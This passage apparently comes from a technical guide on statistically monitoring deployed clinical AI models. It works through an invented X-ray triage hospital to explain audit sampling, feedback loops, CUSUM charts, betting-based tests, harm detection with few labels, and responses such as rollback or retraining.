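The output mix can help detect a degraded model. The degraded model finds 40 of the day's urgent images instead of 48, so it marks about 92 images as urgent instead of 100 if the false alarms stay the same. The daily count varies by 9 or 10 by chance, so nobody would notice the drop on a single day. Over a week the shortfall is about 56 marks, compared with chance variation of about 25, which is enough to justify a closer look. But a fall in the number of urgent patients from 50 to about 42 a day would produce the same shortfall.

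Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that users sometimes notice a failing tool before any monitor does. Basic operational measurements can also give early warning. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment, while nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Missing inputs and late-arriving data gave early signs of trouble, while checks on outcomes had to wait for labels. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, often worsened before the models became noticeably worse at ranking patients. The study is retrospective and can't establish that missing data caused the decline, but counting missing inputs takes so little effort that a hospital hardly needs stronger evidence to do it.

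### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Changes in the inputs are easy to monitor, but they don't reliably show whether the model has become less accurate. The hospital's new clinic for the elderly might set off a drift detector even though the model reads those patients' images just as well. Revised criteria for urgency would not set it off, even though they change which images count as urgent. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, call drift in the inputs neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. They add that a detector can miss real changes in complex inputs such as images, because it would need far more samples than it has.

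A change in the mix of cases can also change a performance measure, even when the model is as good as before. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Its team tracks how many flagged patients staff must screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 from February 2021, when the centre began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still 22. A team that saw only the overall figure might have retrained the model even though its performance in the original group had hardly changed. The broader use still gave staff more screening to do, which the centre might reduce by using the model on fewer patients.

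### Late, missing and self-altering outcomes

Verified outcomes can also mislead if they are checked before they are complete. If a model that predicts readmission within 30 days fails on 1 June, the outcomes for that day's patients are not complete until 1 July. Before then, the known outcomes are skewed, because a readmission counts as soon as it happens, while a patient who stays well counts only after 30 days. In mid-June, every known outcome from 1 June is a readmission. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking predictions against an earlier outcome as a "canary", such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait but would miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

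Labels may also exist for only some cases. If radiologists stop reading the routine queue, the hospital has labels only for images the model marked urgent. When the model degrades, the hospital sees the share of urgent marks that are correct fall from 48% to 43%, but it can't see that misses have increased fivefold. Statisticians call this verification bias, and they described it decades ago in medical tests whose results influence who gets a biopsy. The hospital can correct for it by labelling a random sample of the routine images.

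The hardest problem arises when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high predicted risk may book a follow-up appointment after five days, which may prevent the readmission.

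Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without follow-up. If all 100 get an appointment and the appointments prevent half of the readmissions, 20 are readmitted. The model's positive predictive value then appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If clinicians later stop trusting the model and stop booking appointments, the measured value rises back to 40%, even though the model no longer helps patients.

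Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for monitoring such a model:

- **Average accuracy:** the shares of high-risk and low-risk predictions that are right stay above set limits.
- **Subgroup accuracy:** those shares stay above limits within each chosen group of patients.
- **No overconfidence:** predicted risks are not more extreme than the real risks, beyond a set tolerance, for any kind of patient.

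They test each criterion with data from ordinary practice, where clinicians decide who gets follow-up, and from an experiment that randomly assigns follow-up with known probabilities.

The two accuracy criteria require the analyst to estimate what would have happened if patients had received the other treatment. The usual method weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If high-risk patients have a 10% chance of going without an appointment, each one who goes without counts as ten. The method fails when that chance is zero, and the chance shrinks as clinicians come to trust the model. The overconfidence check doesn't need these weights, because it compares what happened to each patient with the risk predicted for the treatment that patient received. All three criteria require records of everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and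 the outcome when the data come from ordinary practice.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of sudden deterioration. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up detected the change fastest when it affected the whole population, but was among the slowest in some other cases. Its speed was partly due to follow-up having lowered the apparent accuracy before the deterioration began. Of the methods that accounted for follow-up, the overconfidence check was consistently the best at detecting the change. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up and slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up.

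For this case, they consider it reasonable to check for overconfidence using data from ordinary practice. The hospital then doesn't have to randomise care, but an alarm may only mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from simulations of a single use.

A test of this kind can show that performance has changed but not by how much. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimate the performance itself:

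Corrected positive predictive value = observed value − (model's effect on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the readmission example, the model flags 10% of 1,000 patients and prevents 20 readmissions, so its effect on the readmission rate is −0.02. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, which matches the true value. In the preprint's simulations, when the model raised the rate of intervention by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by about 65% and the uncorrected sensitivity by about 40%, while the corrected values stayed close to the true ones.

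The correction requires a good estimate of how well the intervention works, and nobody can fully test whether unrecorded factors have distorted that estimate. Ansari and colleagues also discuss withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. This gives clean data but may deny those patients a benefit. Tracking patients' overall results avoids withholding the output, but it can't distinguish a bad model from a good one that clinicians ignore.

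The X-ray hospital can avoid most of this trouble by labeling each image according to whether it shows something urgent, rather than whether the patient later gets worse. How soon someone reads the image affects the patient's outcome but not what the image shows.

### What a random audit can establish

The hospital audits 90 of about 900 routine images a day. If independent random checks find no misses, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper bound on the share of routine images that are misses.

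| Checks without a miss | Upper bound | Days at 90 checks a day | Misses a day at the bound | Share of urgent images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 0.3 | 90 | No limit, since only 50 are urgent |
| 299 | 1% | 3.3 | 9 | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 33 | 0.9 | 1.8% |

Here, a failure rate below 1% still allows the model to miss 18% of urgent images, almost as many as the degraded model misses. The hospital should therefore convert any bound into a number of patients before relying on it.

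A run of 299 clean checks still provides some evidence that the model is healthy, since it happens about 51% of the time with the healthy model and 3.5% of the time with the degraded one. A run of 2,995 clean checks is a poor target because the healthy model misses 0.22% of routine images and would pass only about once in 800 tries.

Counting the misses is more useful. On average, the audit finds 1.4 a week when the model is healthy and 7 when it is degraded. Four or more misses occur in about 5% of healthy weeks and 92% of degraded ones, though where to set the alarm is a separate decision. An audit of 180 images a day would give the same evidence in half the time. These figures assume that staff pick the images at random, the model's error rate stays the same during the count, and the radiologist who checks an image gets it right.

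### Checking risky cases more often

Most checks in a random audit go to images the model was very unlikely to get wrong. Stratified sampling divides the images into groups and samples each group separately. Risk-weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, selects images with a higher chance of error more often, then gives those images less weight in the results.

Suppose 180 of the 900 routine images have borderline scores, and these contain 80% of the misses. The table compares three ways to allocate 90 checks. The variance is for the estimated number of misses per day, so lower is better.

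| Images checked | Misses found a day, healthy | Misses found a day, degraded | Variance, healthy | Variance, degraded with misses spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at random | 0.20 | 1.0 | 18 | 90 |
| 45 borderline, 45 others | 0.43 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 126 |
| 72 borderline, 18 others | 0.65 | 3.3 | 18 | 315 |

With the even split, the hospital checks a quarter of the borderline images and a sixteenth of the others, so it counts a borderline miss as 4 and any other miss as 16. The estimate is as precise as one from about 141 random checks. Shifting more checks to the borderline images finds more misses but makes the estimate no better than a random audit's. The last column shows that if a fault causes errors among images the model is confident about, both weighted designs are worse than a random audit, and the extreme one is much worse.

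*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests, as a research direction, labelling the most uncertain cases. An organisation that labelled only those would never check confident answers, so it would also need to label some cases at random.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They give each group a number of checks in proportion to its size and then favour likely errors within the group:

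Estimated error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases) × (average of z × p/q in that group)

Here z is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, p is the case's chance of selection under plain random sampling within the group, and q is its chance under the weighted scheme. Dividing by q keeps the estimate from being inflated by sampling risky cases more often.

They tested the method on six datasets. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling, so matching it with random sampling would have taken roughly 900 labels. With 500 labels on credit defaults, the method reduced the error by a factor of only 1.42. On a small breast cancer dataset, risk weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling (a factor of 0.92), and adding groups raised the factor to 1.65. On another set of digits, risk weighting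 alone reduced the error by a factor of 3.44, compared with 2.20 when combined with groups. The combination is a sensible default but not always the best choice. An organisation also has to choose its groups and weights before it has the labels that would show how well they work.

### Using a drift signal to decide when to buy labels

A fixed audit labels as many cases when nothing looks wrong as when something does. MLDemon, a method that Ginart and colleagues first released in 2021, adjusts the rate of labelling to a drift signal. In most of their experiments, MLDemon compared the model's confidence on the latest 75 cases with its confidence on the 75 before. It ranked the difference against all earlier differences and requested labels more often when the rank was high. It always kept requesting some labels, in case the drift signal was useless. When the user only needed to know whether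 accuracy was above some limit, MLDemon requested fewer labels if its accuracy estimate was far from that limit.

Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with labelling at fixed intervals and with labelling only after a drift alarm. They used eight data streams, including spam, weather and faces during a simulated spread of mask-wearing. MLDemon had the best balance of error and labelling cost in 19 of 24 comparisons. When labels were scarce, its average error in estimating accuracy was about 20% lower than that of labelling after alarms. In the other five comparisons, it was at most 22% worse than the best method according to the paper's table, or 18% according to its text.

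The mathematical analysis of MLDemon supports always labelling at some minimum rate. If accuracy changes only gradually, both MLDemon and labelling at fixed intervals can keep the error within a chosen tolerance. Labelling only after alarms has no useful guarantee, however good the detector is. In the worst case, halving the tolerance takes roughly eight times as many labels. The analysis doesn't cover sudden changes such as a scanner fault, and the method assumes that labels are correct and arrive immediately. A same-day audit of X-rays comes close to meeting those conditions, but a model of 30-day readmission doesn't, because confirming an outcome can take 30 days.

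In later work, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro choose each batch of cases all at once, because adaptive methods are awkward when staff label in batches. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), uses no new labels and is designed to flag harmful shifts while ignoring harmless ones. It has statistical guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rate varied between runs and it needed careful tuning. Like any method without labels, it would miss the revised criteria for urgency, so it could help the hospital time its audits but could not replace them.

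### Monitoring in radiology departments

Direct evidence from live monitoring is still limited, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts, covering 17 in-house radiology algorithms with more than 10,000 runs a week at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Staff receive automatic alerts daily, review trends weekly and examine each algorithm in depth once a year.

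Counting runs caught two failures. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres dropped to zero runs after someone changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer sent them to it. Another, which outlines the prostate, stopped after a change in the technical architecture, and the clinic retired it. These algorithms normally ran about 29 and 32 times a week. Nobody would have noticed either failure in the total, because one other algorithm accounted for nearly 80% of all runs. But counting each algorithm separately can cause false alarms, because one that averages four runs a week will have a week with none about once a year by chance.

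A third problem was an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It kept failing, and the cause took longer to find because each fault report seemed to describe a unique case. When the algorithm worked, specialists finished in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 when they had to start from scratch. The annual review traced the failures to very large images and thin slices, often from a new type of CT scanner, so the clinic stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

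These examples show that signals that are easy to collect can detect broken connections and crashes. They give little information about wrong answers, which the clinic relies on its staff to catch. Radiologists formally accept or reject the output of only four of the algorithms, and Cook and colleagues don't report how many errors the monitoring missed.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Britain of a platform that analyses images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. The team ran 898 stored chest X-rays at one site and 564 at another through two commercial AI tools. The team included researchers from Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

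At the first site, the platform flagged 78 images as unusual, and most of them had real issues such as poor positioning or implants. But the threshold was close to the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so it would have flagged nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality. The platform also signalled a change in the mix of outputs for four findings across the two tools. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5% and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts.

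The researchers also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the tools' output in ten sessions. Agreement stayed flat at the first site. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%, although no individual reader crossed the control limits. Without verified answers, nobody can tell whether those readers had learned when to trust the tools or had stopped checking them. A falling override rate in the X-ray hospital is ambiguous for the same reason. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second site's data, so they could not analyse its images or output mix. An organisation should keep such data for longer than its label delay, or it may have nothing to compare with the outcomes.

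A person reviews the output of every Mayo Clinic algorithm. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider removing human review for X-rays that AI classifies as normal. UK radiation rules currently prohibit this by requiring a human to sign off each report. Pressure to change the rules comes from a 30% shortfall in radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

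If no radiologist read the images, hospitals would lose their usual audits of discrepancies. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random sample of the images that AI classifies as normal. They expect adverse event reports to be insufficient because staff rarely file them for medical devices.

The selection may have to be large. The models in the studies they cite achieved sensitivities above 99% but correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal images. Suppose the invented hospital's model missed 1% of urgent images and cleared 67% of the rest. It would clear about 640 images a day, including one urgent image every two days, and an audit of 90 cleared images a day would find one of these misses about every two weeks. To notice a fivefold rise in misses as quickly as in the original example, the hospital would have to check about 255 images a day, or 40% of those the model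 cleared.

Some of that reading would also be useful as training. Radiologists who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what is normal, and Nash and colleagues suggest that trainees practise by giving second reports on images that AI has cleared. If those reports also serve as the audit, an experienced radiologist should settle the disagreements. The hospital will still undercount errors that the trainee and the model both make.

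## Setting alarms when the kind of change is unknown

The hospital has to decide how large a rise in misses should set off an alarm. If it reacts to small rises, it will often interrupt a healthy model. If it waits for overwhelming evidence, more of the urgent images will wait unread. The trade-off is between the mean time to a false alarm while the model is healthy and the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a change to the alarm.

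### Why repeated significance tests fail

The 90-image audit finds four or more misses in about 5% of healthy weeks, so a week with that many misses is significant at the usual 5% level. But a hospital that ran this test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, and a 99.5% chance within two years, even if nothing changed. A daily test at the same level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days.

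If each test uses all the data collected so far, the tests overlap, which slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They used a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But when they rechecked it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

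One solution is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests, giving later tests smaller shares so that the total never exceeds 5%. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the 30th test must be significant at the 0.0034% level. This controls false alarms but detects fewer real changes, because it treats each test as a new chance of error even though each day's test reuses most of the previous day's data.

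### A running sum of evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, avoids separate tests. The hospital keeps one running sum and updates it after each urgent case:

New sum = max(0, old sum + ln(P(result if degraded) / P(result if healthy)))

A miss has probability 20% under the degraded model and 4% under the healthy one, so it adds ln(0.20/0.04) = 1.609 to the sum. A correctly sorted urgent case changes it by ln(0.80/0.96) = −0.182. Starting from zero, a miss takes the sum to 1.61, five correct cases bring it down to 0.70, and another miss raises it to 2.31. If the hospital sets the threshold at 8, five misses in a row are just enough to trigger an alarm.

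The reset at zero matters because the sum falls by 0.111 per case on average while the model is healthy. Without the reset, the sum would be near −332 after 60 healthy days. If the model then degraded, the sum would take about 39 days to reach the threshold.

After the model degrades, the sum rises by 0.2 × 1.609 − 0.8 × 0.182 = 0.176 per urgent case on average. It reaches 8 after about 45 urgent cases, or 0.9 days. The hospital learns of each miss two days late, so the alarm comes about 2.9 days after the change. The degraded model misses about 29 urgent images in that time, 20 of them during the label delay, so faster labels would help more than a more sensitive chart.

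A CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. While the model is healthy, each test has at most a 1 in e⁸ chance of ever reaching the threshold. By a 1971 result of Gary Lorden's, which Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, the mean time to a false alarm is then at least e⁸ ≈ 2,981 cases, or about 60 days. The actual mean is much longer, partly because the values of tests that start one case apart rise and fall together.

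The hospital can run the same chart on its audit of 90 routine images a day. A miss again adds 1.609, but a clean check subtracts only 0.009, because clean checks are almost equally common in both states. The table leaves out label delay, and its last column is approximate.

| Data | Threshold | Detection delay | Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm | Actual mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 urgent cases a day | 5 | 28 cases, 0.6 days | 3 days | 50 days |
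| All 50 urgent cases a day | 8 | 45 cases, 0.9 days | 60 days | 2.8 years |
| 90 audit checks a day | 4 | 443 checks, 5 days | 0.6 days | 6 months |
| 90 audit checks a day | 8 | 886 checks, 10 days | 33 days | 29 years |

Raising the threshold by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of cases to the detection delay but multiplies the time between false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast cases arrive. At the costs used earlier, a false alarm that leads to a week of second readings costs 20 units, and each day of undetected degradation costs about 14. If the hospital verifies every urgent case, a threshold of 8 is cheaper than 5 unless the model degrades more than about 28 times a year. If it relies only on the audit, a threshold of 4 is cheaper than 8 if the model degrades more than about once every 21 months. A hospital would never choose 4 from the guarantee alone, so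 it should simulate the chart with its own numbers.

These figures assume cases are independent. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive observations undermines standard sequential tests. If each urgent patient has two X-rays and the model gets both right or both wrong, a missed patient adds 3.2 to the sum, even though the second image provides no new evidence. The threshold of 8 then protects against false alarms only as well as a threshold of 4 would with one image per patient, and the mean time to a false alarm falls from 2.8 years to about five weeks. Counting patients instead of images would remove this source of dependence.

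### When the change is smaller than planned

The chart also depends on a guess about the size of the change. If misses only double to 8%, the expected step is 0.08 × 1.609 − 0.92 × 0.182 = −0.039. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero, and only a chance cluster of misses can set off the alarm. An alarm takes about 750 cases on average, or 15 days, so most weeks pass without one.

A second chart, designed for a rise to 8%, adds 0.693 for a miss and subtracts 0.043 for a correct case. With the same threshold of 8, it detects a doubling of the miss rate after about 490 cases. When misses rise to 20%, it needs about 76 cases, compared with 45 for the first chart.

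The hospital can run both charts, which is the simplest mixture over change sizes. To keep the false alarm guarantee of 2,981 cases for the pair, it raises each threshold by ln 2, to 8.69. The first chart then needs about four more cases than before to detect a fivefold rise. A fuller mixture averages the evidence over many possible sizes. It keeps the false alarm guarantee under the same conditions but detects a change of any given size a little more slowly, which is worthwhile when nobody knows what kind of failure to expect.

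Another approach is to let the data determine how far back to look. ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results. It considers ways to split the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than a cut-off. For a window of n results split into parts of n₀ and n₁, the basic cut-off is:

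Cut-off = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ))

Here δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm at each step. The method requires results within a known range, such as 0 to 1, and its guarantee assumes that they are independent. The hospital doesn't have to specify the healthy miss rate or the size of the change. If δ is 5% and the miss rate rises to 20% after 1,000 healthy cases, the basic version would need about 290 degraded cases before the averages differed enough to raise an alarm. A refined version that uses the observed variation would need about 135. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change would need 45. Because δ applies to each step separately, the hospital can't treat it as a limit on false alarms over a year.

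### Testing by betting

Several recent methods treat monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose the hospital bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 4%, starting with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each urgent case, it updates the wealth:

New wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − 0.04))

In this formula, x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct case, and λ is the size of the bet, which the hospital chooses before knowing the result. With λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.92 and a correct case multiplies it by 0.92. After one miss, the wealth is 2.92. A correct case then reduces it to 2.69, a second miss raises it to 7.84, and a third raises it to 22.9.

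If the miss rate is 4%, the average factor is 0.04 × 2.92 + 0.96 × 0.92 = 1, so the hospital can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it. This wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, no matter when you stop. The guarantee holds as long as each case's chance of a miss, given everything before it, is at most 4%.

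The CUSUM uses the same kind of bet but adds a reset. Its steps of 1.609 and −0.182 are the logarithms of 5 and 0.833, the factors for λ = 4.17. Without a reset, ten healthy days would typically reduce the wealth in the example to about a hundred-millionth. A fivefold rise in misses would then take about 146 cases to detect, compared with 20 at the start. With a reset, the hospital detects late changes sooner, but it gets a guaranteed mean time to a false alarm instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one.

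The hospital could also place such bets against every possible miss rate at once. The rates against which its wealth has never reached 20 form a 95% confidence sequence, a range that updates with each case and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true miss rate throughout monitoring. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one moment chosen in advance.

### Tests for any change and tests for harmful change

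A conformal martingale uses betting to test whether the data have changed at all. The hospital first scores each case for how strange it is, such as by how far the model's prediction was from the correct answer. It then ranks each new case among the old ones. If only 2 of 99 earlier cases are stranger than the new one, its conformal p-value (the share of cases at least as strange, with ties broken at random) is between 0.02 and 0.03. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε = −1 is a bet that p-values will be small, so a p-value of 0.025 multiplies the wealth by 1.475.

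If the data are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average factor is 1. The chance of ever reaching a threshold c is then at most 1/c. The hospital doesn't need to know the distribution of the scores. But an alarm is only evidence of a change, which may be harmless or even an improvement.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data to show how conformal martingales can fail when the share of one class changes. In one test, the share rose from 25% to 75%, which cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and they ran 50 martingales. When the change had happened before monitoring began, the evidence did not grow in any run, because all the data came from the same shifted distribution. When 100 normal cases came first, only a small fraction of the runs detected the change. Slow harmless and slow harmful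 drifts produced similar charts.

Their own method tests for harm directly. It compares the model's error on live cases with its error on a labelled sample from before release:

Alarm if lower bound on live error > upper bound on earlier error + tolerance

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so staff can check it after every case. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method doesn't assume any particular form of change, but it needs correct labels, independent cases and a measure of error with a known maximum.

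In the image tests, the researchers trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested whether errors had risen by more than 10%. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although it looks to people like the mildest distortion. In a second test, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers defined harm as a drop of five percentage points in how often the set contained the right label. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused such a drop. Staff who judged harm by looking at the inputs would probably have worried about the wrong distortions.

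This method's weakness is that it tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long record of good performance delays the alarm, whereas an ageing system needs the alarm to become faster. Suppose the hospital tolerates a rise of five percentage points, from 4% to 9%, and the miss rate jumps to 20% after 100 days at 4%. The average takes about another 45 days to pass 9%. If the jump came after only ten days at 4%, it would take about 4.5 days.

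Starting a new test at every case solves this, but as with the CUSUM, the guarantee is then on the mean time to a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of error, that mean is only guaranteed to be at least 20 cases, so each test has to be far stricter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) builds one confidence sequence forward from the start and another backward from the latest case, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. Its expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

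Prinster and colleagues argue that tracking error tends to be slower and to use data less efficiently than conformal martingales. Their method, WATCH, is designed to keep the martingales' speed without raising alarms for mild changes. For example, if patients become younger, WATCH gives young patients in the earlier data more weight when it ranks new cases, so the shift in age alone doesn't make those cases look unusual. A separate martingale that uses only the inputs determines when this adjustment starts.

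The WATCH paper illustrates this with an invented model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A mild shift towards young adults raised no alarm. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data raised one, because the earlier data contained too few comparable cases. A new infection that was especially severe in children also raised an alarm, but the martingale for inputs did not, so WATCH would attribute the alarm to concept drift. That diagnosis would be less reliable for X-rays than for a single number such as age, because tests of the inputs can miss changes in images.

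Prinster and colleagues report that their method did better than earlier ones in experiments on real datasets. They later corrected their theory, which had omitted a necessary assumption, and say that the correction doesn't affect their experimental claims. The false alarm guarantee still requires the weights to describe the shift correctly.

For the hospital, a test that detects a change in the data gives someone a reason to look at the scanner logs, which takes little effort. A test that detects a rise in errors is a better trigger for interventions that disrupt the service.

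### Detecting harm with few labels or none

Direct tests for harm need labels, and researchers have tried to reduce how many are needed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses none after deployment. A second model is trained to estimate the deployed model's error from the input alone. Its estimates are rough, so the method uses them only to flag likely large errors and monitors the share of cases flagged.

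To test this, they left parts of four datasets out of the training data and gradually reintroduced them, which produced 7,273 shifts. Their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. An alternative that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the methods defined harm differently. Under the first method's definition, 2,971 of the shifts were harmful, compared with only 1,218 under the second's.

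They also tested models that predict income from US census data, trained on one state's 2014 data and applied to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the alternative, and fewer than 2% of the method's alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the shifts the method missed may have been trivial.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the share of cases the second model wrongly flags doesn't rise after deployment. The hospital's new clinic for the elderly could break this assumption. If the second model flags frail patients' images as likely errors when the X-ray model reads them well, flags will increase even though no patient is worse off, and nobody could discover this without labels.

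Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many from another model:

Estimated error rate = rate according to the other model, on unchecked cases + (true rate − rate according to the other model, both on checked cases)

Suppose the second model labels 6% of unchecked images as errors. On the checked images, it labels 5% as errors, while radiologists find 3%. The estimated error rate is 6% + (3% − 5%) = 4%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the extra labels are bad. The method can also use past data to set how much weight the extra labels get.

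In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In the first task, noise in photographs gradually increased, and average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. In the second task, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 530.

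The gain is modest, at 20% of the delay in the first task and 12% in the second, and it depends on the labelling model. With a fixed weight on the extra labels, the weakest labelling model gave an average alarm time of 528, hardly earlier than with no extra labels, and GPT-4.1 gave 461. Letting the method adjust the weight lowered these to 509 and 450. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an organisation with a stricter limit would wait longer for an alarm. Because they track average error since the start, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, a long period of good performance before the change would also delay the alarm.

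The British test of two commercial chest X-ray tools used a CUSUM on the tools' outputs, again without correct answers. Luis and colleagues first estimated each patient's chance of a positive result from age and sex, then compared each result with that estimate to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. In the sum for detecting a doubling, a positive result adds 0.60 if its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%, because a less expected positive is stronger evidence that the odds have doubled.

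No simple formula gives the threshold when every patient has a different expected probability, so they simulated 5,000 stable histories for each finding and chose the threshold that about 5% of the histories crossed. This is a sensible way to set an alarm, and it would also work for the X-ray hospital. However, age and sex account for only part of the differences between patients, so the signals could reflect sicker patients as easily as a change in the software.

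### Failures that leave the signal unchanged

If a failure does not change the distribution of the measured signal, any rule that uses only that signal is as likely to raise an alarm after the failure as before it. More data, a lower threshold or a better statistical method cannot change this.

The hospital could have such a failure even with perfect labels. Suppose 10 of its 50 daily urgent cases are elderly patients, and a software update raises the miss rate among them from 4% to 16% while lowering it among everyone else from 4% to 1%. The model still misses two urgent images a day, so the CUSUM behaves as it did before, even though these elderly patients are now four times as likely to wait.

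In other cases, the hospital measures the wrong thing. For example, if it monitors only the images, it will miss a change in the criteria for urgency. Even a radiologist's labels don't reveal errors that the radiologist also makes.

The remedy is to add another measurement, such as a separate chart for elderly patients. With a threshold of 8, that chart would detect the 16% miss rate among elderly patients after about 77 of their urgent cases, or eight days. But each added chart increases the chance of a false alarm. To keep the original false-alarm guarantee with ten charts, the hospital would raise each threshold by ln 10, to 10.3. The chart for elderly patients would then need about 99 urgent cases, or ten days.

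## Choosing between retraining, alerting, restricting and rolling back

When an alarm goes off, something has probably changed, but the hospital still has to decide what to do. It may need one action to protect patients today and another to repair the cause, and it has to diagnose the cause before choosing the repair.

### Eight responses

| Response | What it repairs | Main cost | Typical speed | Can the hospital undo it? |
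|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | Any harm that goes on | Immediate | Yes, but not the harm |
| Alert | Nothing until a person acts | Staff time | Minutes | Yes |
| Restrict | Nothing, but limits harm where the model is weak | Work that returns to people | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Recalibrate | Scores that run too high or too low | Some labels and a check | Hours to days | Yes, by restoring the old settings |
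| Retrain | An outdated link between inputs and answers | Many labels, computing and testing | Days to weeks | Only if it keeps the old model |
| Roll back | A faulty release | Any improvements in the newer version | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Suspend | Nothing, but stops harm from the model's output | All the model's work returns to people | Minutes, if staff are available | Yes |
| Retire | Nothing, but ends a use that no longer pays | A replacement | Weeks to months | Hardly, once staff and software have gone |

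The second reading described in earlier sections is a restriction, because the model still sorts the images but its output alone no longer determines which ones can wait.

Two recent proposals assign relative costs to some of these responses. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an alert costs 5% as much as a retraining and a rollback 20% as much. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost of a rollback at 12.5% of that of a retraining, and the cost of a recalibration at under 2%. Both sets of figures are assumptions, so an organisation should substitute its own.

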